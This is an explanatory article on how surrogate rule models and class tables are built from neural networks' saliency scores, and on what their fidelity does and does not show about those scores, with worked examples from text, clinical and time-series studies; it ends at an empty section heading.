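# Fidelity of surrogate rule models built from a neural network's saliency scores, and the effect of thresholding

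## Saliency scores, surrogate models and fidelity

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into an output, such as the name of a class, through a long chain of arithmetic that nobody can read as a set of reasons. Saliency methods give each input a saliency score (also called an attribution score), which is meant to measure how much that input mattered to the output. The scores describe one case at a time, but some researchers combine the scores from many cases into a single simple model that imitates the network, called a surrogate model. The surrogate's fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the network, and researchers have used high fidelity as evidence that the scores were good.

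The example throughout is a small text classifier from *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018). It is a neural network trained to sort messages from old internet discussion groups into four topics: space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. Its input is a list of 30,346 numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. A word's number is zero if the message does not contain it, and is larger the more distinctive the word is of that message. The network has two hidden layers of 100 units each. It outputs a probability for each topic and picks the topic with the highest. Suppose it classifies a message containing "shuttle", "orbit" and "battery" as space. A saliency method should identify which of these words were responsible.

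### How inputs get their scores

The oldest approach scores a word by its gradient, the slope that measures how fast the probability of the chosen topic would change if the number for "orbit", for example, changed by a tiny amount. A positive slope means that more of the word makes the topic more probable, and a negative slope means that it makes the topic less probable. However, a slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a one-input model f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the gradient makes the only input look nearly irrelevant. Integrated Gradients recovers the full 0.993 by averaging the slope along a straight line from a reference input (here x = 0) to the actual one, then multiplying by the distance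 between them.

Relevance propagation starts from the output value and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and two units contribute 3 and 1 to it, they get 0.6 and 0.2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the words' scores add up to the output. The method needs only one backward pass, so it takes little compute. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a recent comparison of image classifiers, mostly uses propagation methods of this kind.

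Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, compute each position's new value as a weighted average over other positions. These attention weights can be used as saliency scores without further computation, but a large weight on a word is weak evidence that the output depended on it. Sarpong and Commey review work showing that quite different attention weights can produce the same or nearly the same prediction.

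Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. If replacing the number for "orbit" with zero lowers the probability of space from 0.9 to 0.6, "orbit" scores 0.3. This goes wrong when inputs are redundant. If either "shuttle" or "orbit" is enough for the network to output space, removing one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, deal with this by adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each word makes when it is added. Whichever of the two words is added first gets the credit, so each scores one half on average. An exact calculation needs the network's output for every subset of the inputs, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so in practice people estimate the values by sampling.

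These methods often disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, an earlier study of six methods on four tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some of this disagreement is not error. For example, suppose a model computes f = x₁x₂ and both inputs equal 1. Measured from the reference input (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. Measured from (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because only x₂ has changed. Both results are correct for the reference input used. There is therefore no agreed set of true scores to check a method against, and any test of scores has to be indirect.

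### Pairs of inputs, and the network as a whole

The scores so far are first-order, meaning that each input gets one number. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as reference, Integrated Gradients gives each input one half in both the multiplying model and an averaging model, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2. But with only one input present, the multiplying model outputs 0 and the averaging model outputs one half. A second-order score, which is assigned to a pair of inputs, can distinguish the two models. One simple version takes the output with both inputs present, subtracts the output with each one alone, and adds back the output with neither. The result is 1 for the multiplying model and 0 for the averaging model.

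Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) argue in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that methods lose important information when they reduce interactions to one score per input. Attention weights are already second-order, since each links two positions, and Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have pairwise versions. But these pairwise versions need a lot of computation at scale. The newsgroup network's vocabulary, for example, contains about 460 million pairs of words.

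All of these scores, first-order or second-order, are local explanations, meaning that they concern a single case. A global explanation covers the network's behaviour on all inputs. Score maps for many messages still describe each message separately, and averaging them into a ranking of words loses information. As Sushil and colleagues point out, a list of important features no longer shows how the features interact or which class each belongs to. "Key" might rank high because its presence favours cryptography, because its absence favours electronics, or because it matters only alongside another word, and the ranking would not show which.

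It is also unclear whether saliency scores can be added across messages, because a score of 5 in one message need not mean the same as a score of 5 in another. Schwenke and Atzmueller hold that any global use of scores must assume they are comparable between cases, and they took their earlier measurements to suggest that this is only partly true.

### Surrogate models and fidelity

A surrogate model supplies what the pile of maps lacks, a statement of how inputs combine to give a class. It can take many forms. One is a table that stores a weight for each class and input value, and classifies by adding up the weights. Another is a rule list. An invented one for the newsgroup network might run:

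1. If "orbit" occurs, output space.
2. Otherwise, if "patient" occurs, output medicine.
3. Otherwise, if "key" occurs and "circuit" does not, output cryptography.
4. Otherwise, output electronics.

As *RuleMatrix* (2018) explains for lists of this type, a rule applies only if no earlier rule did, so a message with both "orbit" and "patient" is labelled "space". This list is a global surrogate because it gives an output for every message. A local surrogate imitates the network only for messages similar to a given one.

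Surrogate models are older than most saliency methods. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to approximate a trained network, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN uses the network to classify the training examples and additional artificial ones, and fits the tree to those classifications. Craven and Shavlik evaluated the trees on unseen cases by accuracy, the percentage of cases the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity, the percentage on which it gives the same class as the network.

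On a set of heart-disease records, the tree's accuracy was 81.8% and its fidelity, the share of cases in which it matched the network, was 94.1%. The network's own accuracy was 84.5%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree was correct in 87.6% of cases but matched the network in only 85.7%. A change that raises fidelity can also lower accuracy. If the newsgroup network wrongly files a message about a satellite's wiring under electronics, a surrogate that does the same gains fidelity and loses accuracy.

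In a more recent example, Eshbaugh (*Faithful to What?*, 2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. Because the output is a quantity and not a class, Eshbaugh measured fit with R², roughly the share of variation that a model reproduces. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs. On the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78. The surrogate missed only a small share of the network's behaviour, but that share included what made the network more accurate than the linear model.

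The word "fidelity" also has a second meaning. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) say an explanation has fidelity if it agrees with the mechanism by which the model reached its output. Others call this faithfulness, and Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) note in *EvalAttAI* that many recent papers treat the two words as synonyms. Craven and Shavlik's measure only compares the surrogate's outputs with the network's, so a surrogate can score well regardless of how either model computes its outputs.

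### Testing scores by removal

Saliency scores are usually tested without a surrogate, by removing inputs in order of their scores and measuring the network's accuracy. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes the two customary orders, "most relevant first" and "least relevant first". If the scores are right, accuracy should drop quickly in the first order and hold up for as long as possible in the second. Thresholding, which ignores every score at or below some cut-off, amounts to stopping the "least relevant first" procedure at a chosen point.

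Nielsen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on image classifiers. In the deletion test, they removed the highest-scored pixels in steps of 5%, up to 45% of the image, and filled the gaps with the average colour. They then compared the fall in accuracy with the fall when pixels were removed in random order. In the insertion test, they started with a blank image and restored the highest-scored pixels first. Restoring only the top 20% of pixels gives the same image as removing the lowest 80%, so insertion is the least-relevant-first order run backwards. The two tests gave contradictory results for the same methods.

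Redundancy explains part of this. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) compares two sets of scores for a picture of a ship, one with its high scores scattered over the image and one with them concentrated. When the high scores are scattered, removing either the high-scoring or the low-scoring pixels first leaves some pixels in every region, so accuracy stays high in both orders. High accuracy counts as success when the low scores are removed first and as failure when the high scores are. Schwenke and Atzmueller prefer to remove low scores first for a related reason. A method may correctly identify one sufficient set of inputs but leave a redundant copy unmarked. If the high scores were removed first, that copy would keep accuracy up and make the method look wrong.

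A deeper problem with both orders is that a network needs a value for every input, so an input can be replaced but not removed. The newsgroup network has 30,346 inputs. Setting the input for "medication" to zero means that the word does not occur in the message, which is itself information, because a message without "medication" is less likely to be about medicine. In images, the substitute is typically a black or average-coloured patch, and the result may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

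In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly reported a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out parts of the scan that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, it switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking shifted predictions systematically towards "healthy" across the scans. A fall in accuracy after masking may therefore be caused by the mask itself rather than by the loss of the information it covered. Perturbation scores have the same problem because they are calculated from masked inputs.

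One can reduce this bias by filling the masked region with realistic content, changing the network's design, or retraining it on masked data, though retraining brings a complication of its own. Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a small linear correction that moves its outputs on masked inputs back towards its outputs on the originals. This reduces the bias, but the network is still processing a placeholder.

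### What agreement could show

A surrogate that adds up stored weights avoids this problem because it can leave a term out of the sum. This is one reason Schwenke and Atzmueller use surrogates to test saliency scores. They argue that if scores approximate importance, some method must be able to classify with them, much as a linear model classifies with its weights. On this view, high fidelity in a surrogate built from the scores is a sign that the scores contain the information the network uses.

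High fidelity does not require good saliency scores, since TREPAN's tree matched its network on 94.1% of heart-disease cases without using any. Two models can also give the same outputs for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly each model favoured an answer and how much that preference shifted when they removed a single sentence. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the preferences and 0.45 for the effects of removal. The gap narrowed once they took the correct answer into account, and reversed for questions that both models got right, so some of the apparent agreement came from the models reaching the same answer.

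These language models were trained independently, and a surrogate built from a network's own saliency scores is more closely tied to that network than they are to each other. But even if the surrogate gives the same outputs as the network, its scores may not mark the inputs the network relies on, because the surrogate could produce those outputs in a different way.

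## Rule lists learned from saliency-weighted inputs

Sushil and colleagues weighted the newsgroup network's inputs by saliency scores before passing them to a rule learner, so that the resulting rule list would reflect how the network uses its inputs. Their pipeline is an early example of a global surrogate built from saliency scores.

### From gradients to signs

The first step calculates the gradient of the predicted topic's output for each of the 30,346 inputs. For message j, the score of word k is

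S_k = ∂o_m / ∂i_k,

where i_k is the word's number and o_m is the output for topic m, the topic the network chose. If the network classifies a message as space, every score in that message measures an effect on the space output. In a message classified as medicine, the scores measure effects on the medicine output.

The second step multiplies each gradient by the word's input value, and the third keeps only the sign of the product. Suppose that, in the message about a shuttle, "orbit" has a gradient of 0.8 and a value of 0.4, "battery" has −0.3 and 0.2, and "medication", which does not occur, has −0.5 and 0. The products are 0.32, −0.06 and 0, so the rule learner receives 1, −1 and 0. Input values are never negative, so multiplying by them cannot reverse a gradient's sign. Because the third step discards the size of each product, the multiplication only serves to set absent words to 0.

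Sushil and colleagues reduced the scores to signs because conditions such as "orbit = 1" are easier to read than conditions on decimals. As a result, the learner receives the same value for a word with a barely positive score as for one with a very high score. The pipeline has no threshold at this point, so every nonzero score counts fully.

The value 0 is ambiguous because the product is zero if the word is absent or if its gradient is zero. When Sushil and colleagues inspected the gradients of the test messages, they found only one zero, for a word that appears in none of the rules. In their rules, 0 therefore means that the word is absent. For each word that is present, the learner gets one extra piece of information from the network, the sign of the word's score.

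The last step before rule learning cuts the 30,346 inputs to 1,000, using one of two rankings. Sensitivity analysis calculates the root mean square gradient of each of the four outputs with respect to each word, over the messages, and ranks the word by the largest of its four values. Squaring stops positive and negative effects from cancelling. The alternative ranks words by mutual information, which measures how much a word's value of −1, 0 or 1 reveals about the true topic of the training messages. This can place a word high because it separates the topics well, even if the network gives it little weight.

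### How RIPPER-k grows and prunes a rule

The rule learner is RIPPER-k, which William Cohen published in 1995. Sushil and colleagues ran it once for each topic against the other three, with the network's classifications as the target. RIPPER-k divides the messages into a growing set and a pruning set.

A rule starts with no conditions, so it covers every message. The algorithm then adds one condition at a time, such as "circuit = 1", choosing the one with the highest information gain. Suppose the rule covers T messages before a condition is added and t messages afterwards, of which P and p, respectively, are from the right topic. The usual formula for the gain is p × [log₂(p/t) − log₂(P/T)], which favours conditions that exclude messages from other topics and keep those from the right one.

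Suppose the growing set contains 800 messages, 200 of them classified as electronics. The condition "circuit = 1" leaves 20 messages, all electronics, and has a gain of 20 × (0 + 2) = 40. The condition "power = 1" leaves 60 messages, 45 of them electronics, and has a gain of about 45 × (−0.42 + 2) = 71. The algorithm picks "power" even though a quarter of the messages it covers belong to other classes, then searches for more conditions to exclude them.

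A rule grown this way usually fits the growing set too closely, so the algorithm tests it on the pruning set and deletes conditions from the end, one at a time, until a deletion no longer reduces the error. It then sets aside the messages the finished rule covers and grows the next rule on the rest. It stops when a new rule is wrong about more than half of the messages it covers in the pruning set. Any message that no rule covers goes to a final class, "others".

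Sushil and colleagues point out that if several words usually occur together, the algorithm may use only one of them. A word's absence from the rules is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it.

### The newsgroup rules

The network reached an F-score of 0.82 against the true topics of the test messages. The rules' fidelity is an F-score measured against the network's classifications instead. Precision is the share of messages the rules assign to a topic that the network also assigns to it. Recall is the share of messages the network assigns to a topic that the rules also assign to it. The F-score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and overall fidelity is the average F-score over the four topics. Each cell of the table gives the result for words chosen by mutual information, then for words chosen by sensitivity analysis.

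| Topic | F-score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.68 / 0.70 |
| Electronics | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.64 / 0.63 |
| Cryptography | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Average | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.68 |

The rules are rarely wrong when they apply, but they fail to cover much of the network's behaviour. Of the messages that the network classified as cryptography, 39% match no cryptography rule. Space is the easiest topic because a single word is often enough to identify it. The rule "space = 1" alone covers 118 messages, and the network classified 116 of them as space. Rules for electronics and cryptography more often need several words.

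One rule in the electronics list has nine conditions. It applies if no earlier electronics rule does and the message contains "used" with a positive score but none of the words "people", "key", "don" (from "don't"), "use", "edu", "medication", "concept" and "did". Of the 43 messages the rule covers, the network classified 36 as electronics. Sushil and colleagues interpret the rule as a process of elimination, in which the absence of "medication" counts against medicine and the absence of "key" against cryptography. This interpretation is plausible, but eight of the nine conditions only test whether a word is absent, which a learner could check in the message without any scores.

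A rule for space depends more on the scores. It applies if no earlier space rule does and the message contains "idea" with a positive score and "probably" with a negative one. It covers three messages, all of which the network classified as space. Neither word is about space, and Sushil and colleagues take rules like this to indicate that function words matter to the network's predictions. The signs of the scores may also have helped identify the topic by themselves, since each score was calculated for the topic the network had already chosen.

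Fitting rules to the same classifications using only the presence or absence of words would show what the scores contributed, but Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans did not report this comparison. They tried unweighted inputs in a different task, predicting the true topics of the training messages. The weighted inputs gave an F-score 2% higher in that task, and the two lists for electronics shared three rules. However, the gradients in this run were those of the true topic's output, so the weighted inputs depended on the labels the rules had to predict. Their released code includes the trained network, so the missing comparison could still be run.

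### Different rules with the same fidelity

The rules RIPPER-k finds depend on how it shuffles the messages and on the chosen minimum number of messages a rule must cover correctly. Sushil and colleagues ran the algorithm with 50 random seeds and a wide range of minimums. The F-scores varied a great deal, and the researchers kept the best list for each topic. They also learned the rules from the same test messages on which they measured fidelity, because they wanted to describe the network's behaviour on those messages rather than predict new cases. The 0.80 is therefore the best result of many attempts, measured on the same messages used to fit the rules.

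They then compared each chosen list with all lists whose F-scores were within 1% of the chosen list's. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for mutual information and the second for sensitivity analysis.

| Topic | Standard deviation of F-score | Rules shared with the chosen list | Messages classified the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | about 10% | 79% / 90% | 97% / 98% |
| Medicine | about 18% | 63% / 68% | 96% / 94% |
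| Electronics | about 17% | 52% / 57% | 94% / 93% |
| Cryptography | about 14% | 50% / 48% | 97% / 97% |

The figures for shared rules count two rules as different even if they differ in only one condition. The figures for shared classifications can make the lists seem more similar than they are. The chosen electronics list assigns only 298 of 1,579 messages to electronics, so a list with no rules would classify 81% of the messages the same way. Even so, for electronics and cryptography, close to half the rules could be exchanged for others with almost no effect on fidelity, so fidelity is not a reason to prefer the words in one of these lists to the words in another.

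### Scored phrases in clinical notes

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, extended the approach to recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. These networks represent each word as a list of numbers, with a gradient for each number. Sushil et al. multiplied each number by its gradient and summed the products to get one score per word. They then scored each phrase of one to four words, with up to two words skipped in between, by averaging the scores of its words.

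The input to the rule learner is a table of the 5,000 phrases with the highest total absolute scores. Each phrase has one of five levels in each document: strongly negative, weakly negative, absent, weakly positive or strongly positive. A different algorithm, PART, learned the rules from training documents, and the researchers measured fidelity on separate test documents.

In a later study, the same researchers also tested rules learned without saliency scores. They assembled artificial medical records from real sentences, labelled a record as septic if it affirmed an infection and at least two of six signs of inflammation, and trained four networks on these records. Rules learned from scored phrases had a fidelity of 98.2% to 99.97%, compared with 75.7% to 84.3% for rules based on the presence or absence of phrases. On real hospital discharge notes, the scored phrases gave 16 rules with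 97.9% fidelity, while presence or absence gave 825 rules with 61.7% fidelity.

The differences are large, but the advantage may come from a better choice of phrases, from the five score levels, or from both. The rules without scores used the most frequent phrases, while the others used the phrases with the highest scores. One rule, which requires "hyperglycemia" and "altered" to have strongly positive scores, suggests that the levels contributed. In the artificial data, every record with an infection sentence also mentions hyperglycemia and altered mental status, whether to affirm or deny them. Within that group, septic and non-septic records can therefore be separated by the levels of these words but not by their presence. However, the levels again depend on the class the network predicted.

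Because the words that determine each label in the artificial records were known, the researchers could also check the word scores directly. For each record, they took as many top-scored words as there were label-determining words and counted how many were the same. The average match was far lower than the fidelity of the rules. It was 50.2% for the network whose two rules reached 99.97% fidelity, and 35.4% for another whose rules reached 99.5%. Some of the mismatch is harmless, because the list of known words includes fillers such as "signs" and "of", and a network may have learned to use words that are not on the list.

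### Scores that only choose the inputs

Other methods use the scores without passing them to the learner as values. Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi (2022), in *Integration of local and global features explanation with global rules extraction*, worked with a network that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They ranked the measurements by importance, removed the lowest-ranked ones and retrained the network on the rest. An existing algorithm, ECLAIRE, then extracted rules from the retrained network. ECLAIRE first learns rules that link hidden-layer activations to the output, then rewrites them as rules about the original measurements.

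One ranking came from an extra network layer with a single weight per measurement, and the other from perturbation scores averaged over about 10% of the training cases. The first ranking gave a fidelity of 0.98, the second gave 0.94, and using only the measurements that both ranked highly gave 0.92. For comparison, Contreras and colleagues ran ECLAIRE on the original network with all 30 measurements. It produced a single-threshold rule with a fidelity of 0.42, but fidelity rose to 0.91 after they reimplemented the network differently.

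The comparison does not isolate the effect of the scores, because each fidelity was measured against a different network, and a network with fewer inputs may be easier to imitate. The test set was small, at about 114 cases, so the difference between 0.91 and 0.94 amounts to three or four tumours. The rule with 0.92 fidelity used one measurement, the number of concave stretches in a cell's outline, averaged over the three highest values. When Contreras and colleagues removed this measurement and retrained the original network, its accuracy fell only from 96% to 95%. Other measurements evidently carry similar information, so a rule can match a network closely while using an input that could be removed with little loss of accuracy after retraining.

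In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) use saliency scores to choose inputs without retraining the network. They calculate the scores in three ways: estimated Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one case. For each case, they divide the scores by the sum of their absolute values and call an input important if its share exceeds 0.01. They used the same threshold throughout and did not measure its effect.

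CFIRE then looks for sets of inputs that are important together in at least 1% of the cases the network assigns to a class. For each set, it draws the smallest box around the raw values of those cases, such as "age between 30 and 45 and income between 20,000 and 35,000". If the box also contains too many cases from other classes, a decision tree divides it. Finally, CFIRE selects a small number of boxes that together cover the class as its rules.

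Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. They did not test a version that chose inputs without scores, but they compared CFIRE with CEGA, an earlier method that learns rules from the same three kinds of scores. On the seven datasets with two classes, CFIRE's average F-scores against the networks ranged from 0.75 to 0.96, and CEGA's from 0.09 to 0.57. They attribute CEGA's results partly to its limit of three conditions per rule, which makes the rules too general. Because the rule learner can also lower fidelity, low fidelity alone doesn't show that the scores are bad.

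With the same learner, different saliency scores can also produce rules that match the network almost equally well but give different accounts of which inputs it uses. For one network that predicts whether people will donate blood, the rules learned from LIME scores used the amount donated and the time since the last donation, and had an F-score of 0.899. The rules learned from Integrated Gradients scores also used the time since the first donation, and had an F-score of 0.895. The time since the last donation appeared only in the rule for donors with LIME, and only in the rule for non-donors with Integrated Gradients.

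Müller and colleagues also checked whether the inputs in a rule were the ones the scores marked as important in the cases the rule covered. In one of the two breast cancer datasets, the rules from LIME scores had an average F-score of 0.95 against the networks, but on average only 35% of the inputs in the applicable rules were important according to LIME. For the rules from Shapley values, the F-score was 0.97 and the share of important inputs was 87%. A surrogate built using scores can therefore match a network closely even if its rules largely depart from the scores in individual cases.

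*CyTReX* (2026), a system for detecting cyberattacks on energy networks, routinely makes such a comparison. If the surrogate's rules use k different inputs, the system compares them with the k inputs that have the highest Shapley values, measuring how much the two sets overlap and whether they agree on the direction of each effect. A separate measure of rule quality combines fidelity, weighted at 0.65, with the number of rules. Low overlap can reveal that the surrogate's rules do not reflect the scores, but high overlap does not show that the network relies on the shared inputs.

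### Shapley values and planted rules

A stronger test needs a model whose rule is already known. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted rules in five language models through conditional instructions. One instruction asked for a long explanation if the topic was uncommon and not too negative. Each model had rated every topic on eleven scales, such as how common, positive or controversial it was. The task was to recover the planted conditions from these ratings and from measurements of the explanations, such as their length.

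Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, gives the rule learner the unweighted ratings but uses Shapley values to steer it. The values, averaged over all topics, determine how often each rating is available when the algorithm builds decision trees, which supply the candidate rules. A second step selects among the candidates by minimising

½‖v − Xw‖² + α Σ |w_j| / (ρ_j + ε).

Here v is the measured property, X records which rules apply to which topics, and w_j is the weight of rule j. The first term is small if the weighted rules predict the property well. The second penalises every rule with a nonzero weight, and the penalty is higher if ρ_j, the average Shapley share of the ratings in the rule, is low. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, and ε prevents division by zero. A rule whose ratings have low Shapley shares therefore has to improve the prediction more to keep a nonzero weight.

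RuleSHAP's top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted one in 57% of cases on average. The figure was 18% when all ratings had equal weights instead of Shapley values, and 31% for RuleFit, the older method on which RuleSHAP builds. The scores clearly helped the learner find the right conditions.

Sovrano also measured whether the top-ranked rule picked out the same topics as the planted one, even if its conditions were different. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median score was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. The two methods were therefore almost equally good at selecting the right topics, although RuleSHAP was nearly twice as likely to name exactly the right conditions. Sovrano does not report this topic score for the version with equal weights. The scores compare the rules with the planted condition rather than with the language model's outputs, so they do not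 measure fidelity in the usual sense.

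## Class tables built by averaging saliency scores

In each of these pipelines, a rule learner chooses the conditions, so the rules depend on the learner as well as the scores. *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2023) builds a surrogate without a rule learner. This surrogate, the Global Coherence Representation (GCR), is a set of tables, one per class, that store the combined saliency score of each input value at each position. Classifying a new case only requires looking up its values in each table and adding the stored scores.

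### From readings to symbols to scores

The method was designed for time series, such as sensor readings, in which each position is a point in time. It first standardises the readings to a common scale, then uses Symbolic Aggregate Approximation (SAX) to replace each reading with one of a few symbols. SAX divides the range of values into bins and gives all values in a bin the same symbol, so with three symbols a reading becomes low, medium or high. The tables need these symbols because a cell can only combine scores from different cases if those cases share a value, and exact decimals rarely repeat.

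Each symbol then becomes a number again, evenly spaced between −1 and 1, so that low, medium and high become −1, 0 and 1. The third step trains the network on these numbers. The surrogate therefore imitates a network trained only on symbols, which can differ a good deal from one trained on the original readings. In 170 training runs on 37 datasets, the two networks had similar average accuracy (62.6% with symbols, 63.9% without) but gave the same output in only 65.9% of test cases. Where the symbol-trained network was at least 75% accurate, their outputs matched in 78.9% of cases with five symbols and 72.2% with three. Some of the disagreement probably comes from training itself, which can give different results even on the same data.

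The fourth step extracts the saliency scores. In 2023 Schwenke and Atzmueller used the attention weights of a transformer. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head produces a matrix of weights, so a network with two layers of eight heads gives 16 matrices per series. Schwenke and Atzmueller merged the matrices into one by taking the sum or the maximum, first over the heads and then over the layers. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, they applied the same steps to 14 saliency methods, most of which give one score per position.

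The last step sorts the scores from all training cases into cells. The class of a case can be its true label or the network's output, but a surrogate meant to imitate the network needs the network's output.

### Single inputs and pairs

The simpler form of the GCR is the Global Trend Matrix (GTM), which has one cell for each combination of class, position and symbol. The Full Coherence Attention Matrix (FCAM) has one cell for each combination of class, pair of positions and pair of symbols. For a series of 100 readings with five symbols, a GTM has 500 cells per class and an FCAM has 250,000.

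A GTM is easier to read. In Synthetic Control, a standard collection of artificial time series, one class falls slowly and another falls suddenly. Both classes' tables have high scores for high symbols at the start of the series and for low symbols at the end. In the slowly falling class, the high scores move gradually through the symbols in between, while in the suddenly falling class they stay on the high symbols for longer and then shift more abruptly.

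Attention weights link pairs of positions, so they fit directly into an FCAM. To get a GTM from them, Schwenke and Atzmueller sum the FCAM's cells over the first symbol of each pair, then take the maximum, median or average over the first position. This leaves one value for each symbol at each position.

Scores from first-order methods have to be expanded instead, so Schwenke and Atzmueller copy the list of l scores once for every position to make an l × l matrix. If a series of two readings has the scores 0.9 and 0.1, both rows of its matrix are 0.9 and 0.1. The copying adds no information about a single case, but it matters when the table combines many cases, because an FCAM separates the scores at one position according to the symbol at another. Suppose a low first reading scores 0.9 when the second reading is high and 0.5 when it is low. An FCAM can store both values, but a GTM has to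 merge them.

### Adding up the stored scores

To classify a series X, the GTM calculates a membership score for each class c:

S_c(X) = Σ_i P_c(i, x_i) / Σ_i max_v P_c(i, v).

Here P_c(i, v) is the value stored for symbol v at position i, and x_i is the symbol X has there. The numerator adds up the stored values for the symbols in X. The denominator is the largest sum any series could reach for class c. The surrogate outputs the class with the highest membership score. Without the division, it would tend to output a class with more training cases or higher saliency scores regardless of the input.

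The formula for the FCAM has the same structure but runs over pairs of positions:

S_c(X) = Σ_i Σ_j P_c(i, j, x_i, x_j) / Σ_i Σ_j max_{u,v} P_c(i, j, u, v).

The score's denominator only approximates the largest reachable sum, because it uses the best pair of symbols for each pair of positions separately. The best pair for positions 1 and 2 might have a high reading at position 1, while the best pair for positions 1 and 3 has a low one. No series can have both, so even the most typical member of a class may score below 1.

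### Sum or relative average

Schwenke and Atzmueller combine the scores in a cell either by summing them or by taking the relative average, which divides the sum by the number of scores in the cell. That number is how often the symbol occurs at that position in that class, so the sum gives more weight to common symbols, and a rare symbol with a high score can become irrelevant. The relative average removes this effect of frequency, but a single unusual case can then determine the value of a rarely used cell.

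With relative averages, a high score doesn't necessarily help classification. If every symbol at a position has the same high average in a class, the position adds the same amount to the total of every series. Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that the symbols are then equally unimportant, although a high score is supposed to mean high relevance. The table distinguishes series by the differences in score between the symbols that could occur at a position.

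### A worked example

Suppose a machine takes two temperature readings, each low (L) or high (H). A network outputs "alarm" if both are high and "normal" otherwise. The training data contain eight cases, with these invented scores:

| Readings | Network's output | Cases | Score of reading 1 | Score of reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | alarm | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H, L | normal | 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
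| L, H | normal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| L, L | normal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores are reasonable. If only one reading is low, that reading is the reason there is no alarm, and it gets most of the score. Sorting the scores by class, position and symbol gives the GTM:

| Class | Reading | Symbol | Scores in the cell | Sum | Relative average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 1 | H | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
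| alarm | 1 | L | none | 0 | 0 |
| alarm | 2 | H | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| alarm | 2 | L | none | 0 | 0 |
| normal | 1 | H | 0.1 four times | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| normal | 1 | L | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| normal | 2 | H | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| normal | 2 | L | 0.9 four times, 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.82 |

Now take the input L, H, which the network classifies as normal. With relative averages, the membership scores are

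- alarm: (0 + 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50
- normal: (0.7 + 0.1) / (0.7 + 0.82) = 0.53

so the surrogate also outputs "normal", by a small margin. With sums, they are

- alarm: (0 + 1.0) / (1.0 + 1.0) = 0.50
- normal: (1.4 + 0.1) / (1.4 + 4.1) = 0.27

and the surrogate outputs "alarm". The network, the cases and the scores are the same in both calculations. The sum goes wrong because the four H, L cases make one cell very large, which raises the denominator for every input in the normal class. Without the division, the totals of 1.0 and 1.5 would have given the right answer.

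Both tables classify the other three inputs correctly, so fidelity on the eight training cases is 8/8 with relative averages and 7/8 with sums.

Setting every score to 1 removes all information from the saliency method and turns the sums into counts of how often each symbol occurs in each class. The table still gives the same output for all four inputs, so its fidelity remains 7/8. With relative averages instead of sums, every non-empty cell becomes 1. The table still classifies three of the inputs correctly, because a low reading never occurs in the alarm class and its cells there are empty. The fourth input, H, H, ends in a tie. The relative average therefore discards how often a symbol occurs in a class, but not whether it occurs at all.

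On real time series, sums did better than relative averages. Schwenke and Atzmueller built tables with the true labels as classes and compared their accuracy with the network's in the 38 runs where the network was at least 75% accurate. With attention weights summed over heads and layers, the FCAM was on average 4.3 percentage points less accurate than the network with sums and 12.2 points less accurate with relative averages. For a GTM averaged over positions, the gaps were 9.4 points with sums and 11.1 with relative averages. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 14 to 25 points. Since sums reflect how often each symbol occurs, some of their advantage may come from the training data rather than the attention weights.

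### Penalising the other classes

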